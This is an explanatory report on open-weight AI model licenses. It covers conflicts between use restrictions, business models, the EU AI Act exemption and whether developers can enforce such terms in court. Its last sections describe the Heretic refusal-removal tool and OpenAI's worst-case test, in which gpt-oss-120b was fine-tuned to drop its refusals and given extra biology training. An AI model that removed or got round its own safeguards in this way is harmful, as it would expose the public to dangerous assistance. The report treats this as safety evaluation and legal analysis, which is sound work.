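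In *How are you handling Gemma's license for commercial apps?*, a developer called Anonymoose107 described a plan to put Gemma in a commercial desktop program. The developer asked whether it was enough to show the restrictions in the installer, include Google's full terms and add the notice file. The respondent summarized the four duties but declined to confirm that the plan met them, since that would require legal interpretation, and recommended a lawyer. The developer had read the terms carefully and wanted to obey them, but couldn't get a clear answer without paying for legal advice.

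### When licenses conflict

Restrictions cause more trouble when a developer combines work from several sources. Someone who modifies Gemma may add license terms, but these must not conflict with Google's. A project that releases its work under the MIT license therefore can't apply that license to a modified Gemma model, because it would permit things that Google forbids.

The GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used free-software license, requires people who pass on a covered program to give recipients the same freedoms, without further restrictions. A developer can still ship a GPL program beside a Gemma model if the two are separate works. If they form a single work, the developer can't comply with both licenses, because Google's terms require the developer to forbid certain uses and the GPL doesn't allow those restrictions.

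Two restrictive licenses may also be hard to combine. A model trained on the output of both Gemma and DeepSeek V3 to perform like them would be a derivative under both sets of terms. Its distributor would have to impose both lists of banned uses and watch for changes to Google's. Courts in California would have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes with Google, and courts in Hangzhou over disputes with DeepSeek.

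Google claims no rights in the text that Gemma generates and doesn't count that text as a derivative, but a model trained on it can be one. If a researcher published a large set of Gemma's answers, someone who had never downloaded Gemma could use them to train a model without realizing that Google's terms define it as a derivative. A careful company would want to know where its training data came from to be sure which license applied.

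### What the evidence says about lost adoption

No study seems to isolate the effect of a license on a model's downloads or derivatives. The available evidence shows that some developers disliked restrictive terms, but not how many chose another model because of them.

Slashdot's *Google Announces Gemma 4 Open AI Models, Switches To Apache 2.0 License* quotes an Ars Technica report that Google had "acknowledged developer frustrations with AI licensing". In its launch post, Google wrote that it had "listened closely to what innovators need next". But Gemma had become popular under the old terms, and without them it might have had many more downloads or only a few more.

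Comparing Gemma 4's downloads with those of earlier models would not show how much use restrictions reduce adoption, because Google changed the model and the license together. DeepSeek V3 presents the same problem, since it moved to the MIT License in an updated version. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 offers a somewhat better comparison because the company released several sizes at once, all but two of them under Apache 2.0. A researcher could check whether those two attracted fewer derivatives than their size and quality would predict, though this would measure the effect of commercial conditions, not of bans on misuse.

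Surveys don't show how much use restrictions burden developers. In a survey reported by Mozilla, 1,411 developers chose the main challenges of using open models from a list. High computing costs came first, at 27%, followed by security, privacy or compliance concerns, at 26%. The list didn't include license terms. Some developers worried about licenses may have chosen the compliance option, but the survey can't show how many. Mozilla also found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and attributed the difference to tooling.

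How much a restriction hurts a model's developer probably depends on what other models are available. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese business article on the new licenses for large companies, argues that extra conditions become a disadvantage when a similar model is available under MIT. In 2023, a company that rejected one restricted model might have found only weaker alternatives. By late 2025, it could choose among strong models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and OpenAI under standard licenses. Google's terms could therefore have put it at a greater disadvantage without any change in their wording.

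The losses are also likely to be uneven. Jewitt and colleagues found that many developers drop restrictive clauses when they build on a model. A hobbyist who does this faces no penalty, but a bank or public agency is more likely to have lawyers check the license before anyone installs the model. Restrictions may therefore have little effect on total downloads while driving away some of the customers who would have paid for other services.

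### How a free model makes money

A use restriction can reduce a developer's income if it stops potential customers from trying the model. A developer that gives away its weights can still earn money from hosting and support, as Mistral planned to do, and each additional download costs it almost nothing. Some people who try the free model will later want it hosted so that they don't have to buy and maintain the machines it needs. Others will run it on their own equipment but pay for installation and customization.

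According to Huxiu, Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, limited its first ChatGLM model to non-commercial research, then let companies use the next two commercially for free if they registered. It has used the MIT License for its main open models since GLM-4.5, released in 2025. Its latest smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, has the same license.

Zhipu's revenue was 724 million yuan in 2025. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that 73.7% of this came from installing models on customers' own equipment and 26.3% from cloud services. Most of the revenue therefore came from organizations that paid to run Zhipu's models themselves, even though anyone could download its main new models that year for free.

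Within months the balance reversed, and most of Zhipu's revenue came from its own platform and API, the interface through which other programs call its models. Bamboo Works' *Direct Drive does AI* (2026) puts the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 at 954 million yuan, or about $142 million, of which the platform and API brought in 825 million yuan, or 86.5%. These figures match Zhipu's stock-exchange filing. The platform earned about 28 times as much as it had a year earlier.

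Press figures for the same business vary widely. Huxiu put its annualized revenue at 1.7 billion yuan after the first quarter, which fits the half-year results, but TMTPost's *免费的代价* gave a much higher figure of about $1.6 billion for late August. At that rate, the platform would earn $133 million in a month, more than the roughly $123 million it earned in the whole first half. Sales may have risen that fast over the summer, but the filed revenue is the safer measure because an annualized figure projects a recent rate over a full year.

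According to TMTPost, the MIT License suits a company that earns most of its income from its own API, because letting others download and host the model is a cheap way to introduce more developers to the company and its API. A company that depends on other businesses to host its models has more reason to demand a share of their revenue.

It is harder to tell how much of Zhipu's growth came from the license. In its 2025 results, Knowledge Atlas (2026), the listed company behind Zhipu, attributed its pricing power to its lead in model quality, and the growth in paid use to programming and AI agents. According to Huxiu, Zhipu raised API prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 and usage still rose by 400%, so customers evidently cared about more than price. The company also remains unprofitable, losing 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue.

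DeepSeek follows a similar strategy, but it is privately held and publishes no comparable accounts. Its prices suggest how it expects to earn money. On 13 August 2026 it both released updated V4-Pro weights under the MIT License and announced higher API prices. Huxiu reports that the peak price rose from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Mozilla dates the increase to 16 August and puts the new prices at 2.3 to 4.6 times the old ones, a range that includes Huxiu's figure.

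Anyone may run V4-Pro and sell access to it for less, so DeepSeek needs an advantage other than ownership of the weights. According to leaked notes of an investor meeting cited by Huxiu, founder Liang Wenfeng said that other hosts could not match DeepSeek's costs. The price increase may have weakened that advantage by giving competitors more room for profit. DeepSeek also does not earn income from all the demand for its models. Mozilla found that DeepSeek's models overtook Google's in August as the most requested on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, but OpenRouter can send requests for an open model to other hosts.

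DeepSeek and Zhipu give up little by leaving use restrictions out of the license for the weights, because each can still set and enforce rules for customers of its own hosted service. Google has less need to earn money directly from Gemma, but in the Gemma 4 announcement it described open technology as "good for our company" as well as for its users and the world.

Google still restricts the use of some models. Its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* covers a separate group of models for medical developers. The policy begins with much the same bans as the Gemma policy, and Google can update it in the same way. Medical companies are used to legal review, so these bans may deter fewer of them.

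### The exemption in European law

Open terms can also reduce a developer's legal duties. The European Union AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models partly exempt those with a free and open-source license. The exemption applies only if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that qualifies doesn't have to maintain technical documentation for the authorities on matters such as the training process, computing resources and energy use. It also doesn't have to prepare separate documents for companies that build products on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

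Every developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. An open license does not remove these duties because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, publishing weights does not necessarily reveal what data a developer used or whether it respected copyright.

The most capable models get no exemption. The version of the law in the European Commission's *Article 53*, current to July 2026, excludes models with "systemic risks", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token of text, so a model that used 100 billion parameters for every token would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

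The developer may argue that its model is less capable than this presumption implies, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold. The exemption excludes these models because open weights make a model easier to inspect but do not make it less dangerous, so an open license saves their developers less paperwork than it saves others. These developers must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

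The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They list terms that disqualify a license from counting as open, including limits to non-commercial or research use and a requirement to get permission above a certain number of users. A license that is free for academics but not for businesses also fails, because the exemption requires that the developer not charge for the model.

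The guidelines treat bans on harmful use differently, though not entirely consistently. Under paragraph 80, a license should allow use "without any restrictions" except those on attribution and on sharing under the same or comparable terms. But paragraph 84 allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. These terms must be proportionate and must not unfairly target particular groups of users.

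The second passage is best read as an exception to the first, since otherwise it would have no effect. A law firm might still advise a client to avoid the question. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* says the Commission does not expect developers to use their intellectual property to restrict use, but doesn't mention the exception for safety terms.

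The table shows how the guidelines apply to licenses that developers have used, if the model has no systemic risk and meets the other conditions.

| License | Relevant term | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | No use restriction | Qualifies |
| Mistral Research License | No commercial use | Does not qualify |
| Alibaba's 2023 and 2024 Qwen licenses | Permission needed above 100 million monthly users | Does not qualify |
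| Meta's Llama license | Permission needed above 700 million monthly users | Does not qualify |
| DeepSeek's old license | Eleven forbidden uses | Uncertain |
| Old Gemma terms | Broad policy that Google can update | Uncertain, probably does not qualify |

DeepSeek's ban on manipulating vulnerable groups seems close to what paragraph 84 allows. Its ban on all military use is harder to defend as proportionate because it covers even harmless work. Google's policy has a similar problem because it bans spam and most sexually explicit content, which don't always threaten public safety or fundamental rights. Google can also add new bans later.

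A developer could keep a short, precise list of banned dangerous uses and probably still qualify for the exemption, but it would clearly lose the exemption if it set a threshold for large companies. European law therefore gives developers a stronger reason to drop commercial conditions than to drop bans on misuse. MIT or Apache is still the simplest choice, because the developer then doesn't have to persuade a regulator that each ban is proportionate.

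Some critics think the law is too lenient. inno3's *Open Source and AI* argues that the law's minimal definition of open source encourages "open washing", in which a company calls a model open while restricting its use. It gives Llama as an example. The guidelines partly address this criticism, since they would disqualify Llama for its user threshold. But they leave room for licenses with safety restrictions, which the Open Source Initiative would not accept as open source.

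The exemption also fits the business models of DeepSeek and Zhipu. The Commission does not object to optional paid services alongside a free model, so a company can publish a model's weights and also sell hosted access to it. The company would not qualify if it offered the model only through its own paid service.

Tencent's license shows another way to limit a developer's duties. If a developer clearly bars people from distributing or using its model in the EU, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product there anyway as the responsible provider. The developer avoids those duties but gives up European users.

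Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaching the EU AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments in 2026 delayed other parts of the Act, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that they did not postpone the duties for these models.

Even so, the exemption probably does not explain most of the license changes. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had adopted permissive terms for major models before the Commission published its guidelines, and none of the five companies gave the exemption as a reason. For a company of Google's size, the reduction in paperwork would be small. It could matter more to a small developer outside Europe that has no legal staff there.

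### The argument against controlling users

Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, would object to the Gemma terms even if they had no downside for Google. In his essay *Why Programs Must Not Limit the Freedom to Run Them*, he argues that users should control their software and that a developer who dictates how they may use it takes that control away.

Stallman also doubts that use restrictions would prevent much harm. Fraud is already a crime, so a license that forbids it adds little. A license that forbids torture would not stop a government that practices it, because the developer would have to enforce the license in that government's courts. He does not want copyright to reach this far either, and asks whether readers would accept books that restricted how they could use the information inside.

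People also disagree about which uses are wrong. Stallman, who is not a pacifist, opposes bans on military use, which would apply to a country defending itself as well as to its attacker. Another developer might forbid animal experiments or meat processing. An operating system contains thousands of programs, and if each had its own moral conditions, nobody could rely on the whole system for any purpose without checking every license. Combining Gemma and DeepSeek raises the same problem on a much smaller scale.

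The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source rules out use restrictions, accepts that this gives bad people the same freedom as everyone else. Supporters of this view can disapprove of what those people do and still hold that legislatures and courts should decide which conduct to forbid, since a software company has no public mandate to do so.

Contractor and colleagues, who created Responsible AI Licenses, replied that waiting for legislation has drawbacks too. They wanted developers to be able to act on foreseeable harms before the law caught up.

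This is a good answer to Stallman's point about fraud, because some harmful uses of AI are legal in some countries. A ban on fully automated decisions that damage a person's rights, such as the one in DeepSeek's old license, could protect people where the law does not. The answer is weaker against his point about torture, where the main problem is that a government would ignore the license.

The license writers also took the problem of conflicting terms seriously. In 2024, McDuff and colleagues called for "standardized customization", in which developers would choose clauses from a common set and use software tools to assemble a license. Lawyers could then learn the clauses once, as they have learned MIT and Apache. Common clauses would have made DeepSeek's altered version of the BigScience template quicker to read. But a company selling loan software would still have had to bind its customers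 to the bans and decide what to do if a customer broke them.

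## Whether a developer can enforce a use restriction

Honest companies spend time and money on legal advice because of use restrictions, whether or not anyone enforces them. To stop someone who ignores the restrictions, a developer has to learn of the misuse, find out who is responsible, show that this person violated its legal rights, bring them before a court and win an effective remedy. Suppose a gang runs an older Gemma model on its own computers to write messages that trick people into revealing their bank passwords. Google's terms forbid this, but Google would have trouble with each of these steps.

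The main legal analysis is *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), by Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. They argue that developers probably have no copyright in their weights, that contract law is a weak substitute, and that legislatures should ban harmful uses directly.

### Finding the misuse and the user

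A company that hosts a model can cut off a user without going to court. In January 2024, OpenAI learned that a group supporting Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president, had used its model to build a bot that imitated him in conversations with voters. OpenAI closed the developer's account for breaking its usage policies.

If a gang runs one of Google's open-weight models on its own computers to write phishing emails, Google has no account to close and no record of what the gang does. Google can learn little from the emails, because a phishing email can look identical to an honest one. A developer can build in a hidden mark that identifies the model's output, but someone who has the weights can remove it by altering the model or the software that runs it. The developer therefore depends on victims, police, journalists or the users themselves to reveal the misuse, and it mostly hears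 about breaches that people didn't try to hide.

Even if Google learned that the messages came from Gemma, it would still need the user's name. People who download Llama from Meta's official pages must first accept the license, so Meta has some record of them. But others re-upload popular models, often with the terms changed or missing, and people who download those copies never deal with Meta. Police can compel banks and internet companies to hand over records, but a software company trying to stop a user who never paid it anything would usually have to sue an unknown defendant first and then ask the court for those records.

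### Whether anyone owns the weights

An ordinary software license is enforceable because copying a program without permission infringes the developer's copyright, and the license gives permission on certain terms. If the developer has no copyright, users don't need its permission to copy. Henderson and Lemley think developers probably have no copyright in model weights in the United States, for two reasons.

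US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office has refused to register images that a machine generated from a person's prompt, and it compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley view training similarly, because engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the model's billions of weights.

A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. A forum commenter, cosmojg, cites the ruling to argue that weights have no copyright, but concedes that courts haven't fully tested the point. The ruling offers limited support for this view, because Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, while an AI company would name its engineers.

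The second reason is that copyright protects expression, not function. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system gave no exclusive right to the system itself. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, applies the same principle to weights, which make a system work but can't be read as expression. McCabe, a former chief intellectual-property lawyer at an outsourcing company, thinks Congress and the courts deliberately left such things unowned so that others could build on them.

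A developer could answer that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't easily read that either. Someone who downloads a model also copies the whole file, whereas many of the cases about function involved copying only part of a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, and weights are not. This distinction is reasonable, but developers make many deliberate choices about how a model should behave, and a court might still find enough human creativity in those choices for copyright protection.

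Developers could try to claim copyright in other parts of the model:

- **The training data.** Copyright can protect a creative selection of material even if the compiler owns none of it. But developers collect most of their data automatically, and taking everything available on the internet is not a creative selection.
- **Memorized text.** A developer could train a model to memorize text that it owns and then argue that the weights contain a copy.
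- **The software that runs the model.** Copyright probably does protect this code, but users can usually run the same weights with another program.

European courts have recently considered memorized works, though in lawsuits against developers. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, a Munich court held that song lyrics in a model's parameters count as copies, and mostly sided with GEMA, a music rights group, against OpenAI. The ruling was not final. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies* (2026) discusses a case against the music generator Suno, in which the same court took up the issue again in July 2026. Carpmaels' *Getty v Stability AI* (2026), however, analyzes a case in which the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs.

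Under the Munich reasoning, the rights belong to songwriters, not OpenAI. A developer could try to apply the same reasoning to its own text that a model has memorized, but it would then find it hard to deny that its models also contain other people's work.

Courts elsewhere may see the matter differently. Chinese law governs DeepSeek's old license, for example, and Henderson and Lemley's argument is about American law.

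### Conditions and promises

Even if a court found that Google has copyright in Gemma's weights, Google would still have to show that the gang infringed it. That depends on whether the ban on fraud is a condition or a promise, which lawyers call a covenant. A condition limits the permission to copy, so a user who breaks it may be infringing copyright. A promise leaves the permission in place, so a user who breaks it has only breached a contract.

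| | Copyright claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer needs | Copyright in the weights | An agreement with the user |
| Whom it can sue | Anyone who copies without permission | Only someone who agreed to the terms |
| What the user must have done | Broken a condition connected to copyright | Broken any valid promise |
| Main difficulty | Weights may have no copyright | Loss is hard to prove for a free model |

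The leading American case on the distinction between promises and conditions in a license is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen offered free model-railroad software under the Artistic License, an open-source license, and accused Matthew Katzer and his company of copying it without following the terms. The trial court treated those terms as mere promises, but the Federal Circuit held that they were conditions, which Jacobsen could enforce through copyright.

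The wording mattered because the license introduced its conditions with the phrase "provided that", according to Stanford CIS (2008), Stanford's internet-law center. The court also recognized that people who give software away have economic interests other than payment, such as attracting visitors and collaborators.

Jacobsen might have won very little under contract law. The law firm Brooks Pierce points out in *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law* that damages might have been hard to prove because the software was free. Another firm, Proskauer, in *Federal Circuit Says Open Source License Conditions Are Enforceable as Copyright Condition* (2008), expected the ruling to "greatly bolster" the open-source community's efforts to control the use of its software.

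DeepSeek's old license grants rights subject to its other terms, including the list of forbidden uses, and that wording sounds like a condition. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* is less clear. Under its clause on the acceptable-use policy, users "must" follow the policy, but the clause doesn't use the phrase "provided that".

But better wording might not be enough. Jacobsen's terms governed how people copied and changed his software, which copyright controls, whereas a ban on fraud governs what people do with a model once they have it. Henderson and Lemley note that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, requires a link between a license condition and the owner's rights under copyright.

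The Ninth Circuit set out this rule in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about players who broke Blizzard's terms by using bots in *World of Warcraft*. The court held that this did not infringe Blizzard's copyright. Otherwise, any software company could turn conduct it disliked into copyright infringement by banning it in a license. By the same reasoning, the gang has probably only broken a promise, even if Google owns the weights.

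Someone who re-uploads Gemma without Google's terms would be at greater legal risk, because copyright covers distributing copies. If copyright protects weights at all, Google could therefore enforce the requirement to pass on its use restrictions more easily than the restrictions themselves.

### What contract law can do

Without a copyright claim, Google needs a contract with the gang. Most American courts will find one if a user had reasonable notice of the terms and went ahead. A click on "I agree" makes both easy to prove. But Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, notes that website owners enforce their terms only loosely, partly because it isn't always clear when the terms are binding.

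Developers often claim that people agree to a model's terms by using it. Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 states that anyone who accesses or uses the model agrees to the policy, and Google's Gemma terms are similar. But a court is unlikely to hold people to terms they had no reasonable chance to see. Henderson and Lemley found a web page run by Stability AI where people could use a version of Stable Diffusion without seeing any terms. OpenAI's one-line policy for gpt-oss would be hard to enforce for the same reason against someone who received the weights without it.

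Contracts also bind only the people who agree to them. If a student accepts Google's terms and then gives Gemma to the gang without passing on the terms, the gang has no contract with Google. Google could sue the student for this, but that would not stop the scam.

Google's flow-down clause fails here because the student left the terms out, but even if everyone passes the terms on, the original developer may not be able to enforce them. If a start-up that built on DeepSeek's model puts the restrictions in its contract with a bank, the start-up can sue the bank over a breach, but DeepSeek may not be able to. Courts have occasionally held that restrictions on a piece of software bind its later owners. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would do the same for model outputs, or for anything else in which the developer has no property rights.

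A valid contract might still conflict with federal copyright law. That law overrides, or "preempts", rights under state law that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. The purpose is to stop companies from using standard terms to take control of things that Congress left free to copy. Federal courts disagree about how far this goes:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only the parties. Courts that follow this case rarely override contracts.
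- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius said Google had broken its terms by copying the transcriptions. It did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was really trying to control copying.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge in California, William Alsup, stopped X from using its terms to prevent a company from collecting and selling public posts. Alsup wrote that X was trying to create "its own private copyright system".

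Bans on misuse are more likely to be enforceable than bans on competition. A term that forbids people to train a rival model on a developer's output is close to a ban on copying, and it may also raise antitrust problems. A ban on impersonation or malicious code protects privacy or public safety, so a court may decide that it differs enough from copyright to be enforced. Henderson and Lemley think courts are most likely to enforce bans that are specific and far removed from copying. By that standard, DeepSeek's ban on harassment would be easier to defend than Alibaba's early ban on using Qwen to improve other companies' models.

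McCabe asks courts to look harder at contracts that give a company exclusive control over what a model has learned, but does not claim that such contracts are illegitimate in general. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, emphasize the power of contracts and argue that AI companies' terms have far-reaching effects on American law and policy. They discuss companies that make users accept terms before getting access. Such a company can refuse service to anyone who declines, but Google cannot do this to someone who already has the weights.

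Other laws offer developers little help. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but an openly published model has no lock. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that getting around a model's refusals does not violate this rule. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) reports that a New York judge reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about ignoring robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated programs should avoid. A license term forbidding fraud is even less like a lock than robots.txt, because it doesn't address access to the model at all.

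The main federal law against hacking doesn't help developers enforce use restrictions either. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are allowed to access information on a computer system do not violate the law merely by misusing it. Trade-secret law is also poorly suited to weights the developer has released publicly.

### Courts and remedies

Even with a valid contract and the names of the gang's members, Google might be unable to enforce its restrictions. Its terms require disputes to be heard in Santa Clara County, but a gang in another country could ignore the lawsuit, and Google would have to persuade a court in that country to enforce the judgment.

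A judgment might also achieve little. Contract damages compensate a party for its own loss, but the scam's victims lost the money, and Google had given the model away. A court could order the gang to delete Gemma, but checking every private computer would be hard, and the gang could download another copy in minutes.

California's AI Transparency Act nevertheless relies on developers' power to end a license. An AI company that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the system's ability to put a hidden label on its output. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled that ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. Losing the license could matter a great deal to a business whose customers check its licenses, but it does not stop the model from running.

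AI companies have their own reasons to avoid these lawsuits. Many train their models on websites whose terms may forbid it, and some website owners are suing them. An AI company that won a case based on its standard terms would strengthen website owners' claims against it, while a loss would weaken every developer's use restrictions. Henderson and Lemley suspect this dilemma helps explain why companies with a lot to lose have not sued.

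Use restrictions are easier to enforce when two businesses have a direct contract. The legal publisher Fastcase has sued Alexi, a company that licensed its database, for allegedly using the data to build a competing AI research product. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, Alexi denied any breach before the lawsuit. Fastcase knew its customer, had an agreement with it and could see the product on the market. A model developer has similar advantages when the licensee is a large company with a public product, so revenue conditions are easier to enforce than bans on fraud.

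### What developers have done

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a ban on harmful use, although there had been clear opportunities. Stable Diffusion's license, for instance, forbids using the model to harass others, but people have used versions of the model to make sexual images of others without their consent.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that used altered open models to make such images. The city sued under a California law on business practices, so it didn't need any rights in the model.

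In another case, people who say they were harmed have added the developer Stability AI to a lawsuit over sexual images of children, according to Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing them. They allege that the company removed stronger safety restrictions from a later model because the previous version had proved less popular. A written ban might help a developer in such a case show that it never approved the use, but that would not protect the children.

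After the weights of the first Llama leaked in 2023, Meta sent DMCA takedown requests to sites that hosted unofficial copies. It gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the requests. The episode shows how hard it is to recover published weights, but it is little evidence of whether a developer can enforce bans on particular uses, because Meta was trying to stop unauthorized distribution.

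### The Llama military case

Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), published on 1 November, described a much clearer breach. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them part of the Chinese military's leading research body, had used an early version of Llama to build a tool called ChatBIT. They had adapted the model for military questions, including gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, and described their work in a paper that June. It was unclear whether the military had put the tool into service.

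Meta's policy banned military use, and the company told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized. It also played down the importance of one outdated model, given how much China was investing in AI. Reuters noted that Meta had few ways to enforce its terms because the models were public.

The researchers had published their work under their own names, so Meta did not have to discover the misuse or identify the users. To enforce its license, though, it would have had to prove that they had accepted its terms or that it had copyright in the weights. It would then have needed a Chinese court to act against the Chinese military. Even if a court had ordered the researchers to delete ChatBIT, they could have found another copy of Llama. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he didn't see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie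 jar".

Meta changed its policy that month to allow more military use, opening its models to US government agencies and defense contractors, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. The exemption suggests that the ban had kept some American contractors from using Llama. If so, the ban had restrained companies that Meta was willing to supply but had not stopped researchers linked to the Chinese military.

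### A legal notice in 2026

In May 2026, a company acting for Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project, which makes software that removes a model's refusals. According to the project's statement, relayed in Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, Heretic removed all its altered Llama models from the repositories it controlled.

Meta may have been enforcing a use restriction, since its policy for Llama 3.2 forbids removing safety measures. But the license also contains rules on names and notices, and the project's account doesn't identify the term that Meta invoked. Either way, Meta got the models taken down without a court ruling on whether it owned the weights.

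The notice probably had limited effect, since it could not remove copies people had already downloaded. Heretic also set up a mirror of its project in Germany and began working on ways to keep its models available without relying on any single host. Meta could send a notice because the project operated in public. A person who uses the same software privately would be much harder to find.

### Whether restrictions work without lawsuits

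Supporters of use restrictions can reply that most rules work without a trial. The RAIL Initiative argued that the mere possibility of enforcement would deter misuse. Henderson and Lemley partly agree, since companies may obey a term that a court might not enforce in order to avoid an expensive lawsuit. They also cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law would not enforce it.

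Use restrictions are likely to have the strongest effect on companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* has an entry for researchers, government agencies and others who are unsure whether the license permits their use.

If a model's license bans fully automated decisions, for example, a lender's lawyers might insist that an employee review each case, even where the law does not require it. A license restriction adds much less where the conduct is already a crime, as Stallman argued about fraud.

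A use restriction can also give a hosting company such as Hugging Face a reason to remove a model, although copies may remain elsewhere. Jewitt and colleagues found that people drop restrictive terms from models they build on, which makes the restriction less useful for this purpose.

Developers can also use licenses to influence what people in the field consider acceptable. Some researchers call it stealing to train on another company's output when its terms forbid it. One prominent researcher reportedly left Google over an allegation that the company had trained on ChatGPT output, though Google denied the allegation. OpenAI's terms protected it from competition, but the example shows that people may take such rules seriously without a court case.

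Public criticism works best when outsiders can see the breach. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports that Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, deleted the license file from a model based on DeepSeek V3 in March 2026. Anyone comparing the published files could see that the MIT License was missing. Outsiders cannot similarly see what someone does with a model on a private computer.

Respect for license terms can also discourage useful work. The Llama 3.2 ban on removing safety measures and the similar one in Google's Gemma policy have no exception for researchers, so a careful university might forbid a test that an attacker would run anyway. Any judgment about deterrence has to count the safety research a restriction prevents as well as the misuse.

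Henderson and Lemley are more worried that governments will treat these terms as a working safeguard. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models in areas such as health care and criminal justice, Meta cited the uses that its Llama 2 policy banned. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses, so that public authorities could act against the people responsible regardless of who owned the model.

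They acknowledge as a disadvantage that the US Constitution prevents the government from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a private company may forbid in a contract. For these uses, a license can go further than American law, but only if the developer can find the user and persuade a court to enforce the contract.

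## What developers rely on for safety when the license forbids nothing

A license term gives little protection against a user who ignores it. OpenAI restricted use of its gpt-oss models only by requiring users to obey the law, so it needed other reasons to think the release was safe. It gave these reasons in the model card and in a companion paper by its researchers.

OpenAI wouldn't be able to take the weights back or add safeguards after release, so it assumed that attackers would alter the model and tried to find out beforehand how dangerous an altered version could become.

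### The question OpenAI tried to answer

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this measures only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. They instead tested OpenAI's model after fine-tuning it as an attacker might.

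OpenAI asked whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, to the level OpenAI calls "High". It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in dangerous areas of biology.

The High level comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In biology, a High model would give novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. The framework also covers cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The unaltered gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three areas. The researchers retrained it for biology and cybersecurity only, because they thought it was too far from High in self-improvement for a little more training to get it there.

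OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Because they used OpenAI's own best training methods, the test shows roughly what a sophisticated group could achieve, and a typical criminal would probably achieve less.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. It then refused almost none, and its general abilities stayed about the same. Refusals are the safeguard most chatbot users notice, but they offer little protection against a skilled person who has the weights.

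### Results in biology

The researchers then trained the model further on biology and using a web browser. The table compares the resulting model's scores with those of humans, mostly scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience.

| Test | What it measures | Human score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions | Accuracy about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
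| Virology troubleshooting | Solving problems in virus experiments | 40% on average | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Things people mostly learn by doing the work or knowing the field | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a higher benchmark | Below both |
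| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing errors in procedures that are not online | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below |

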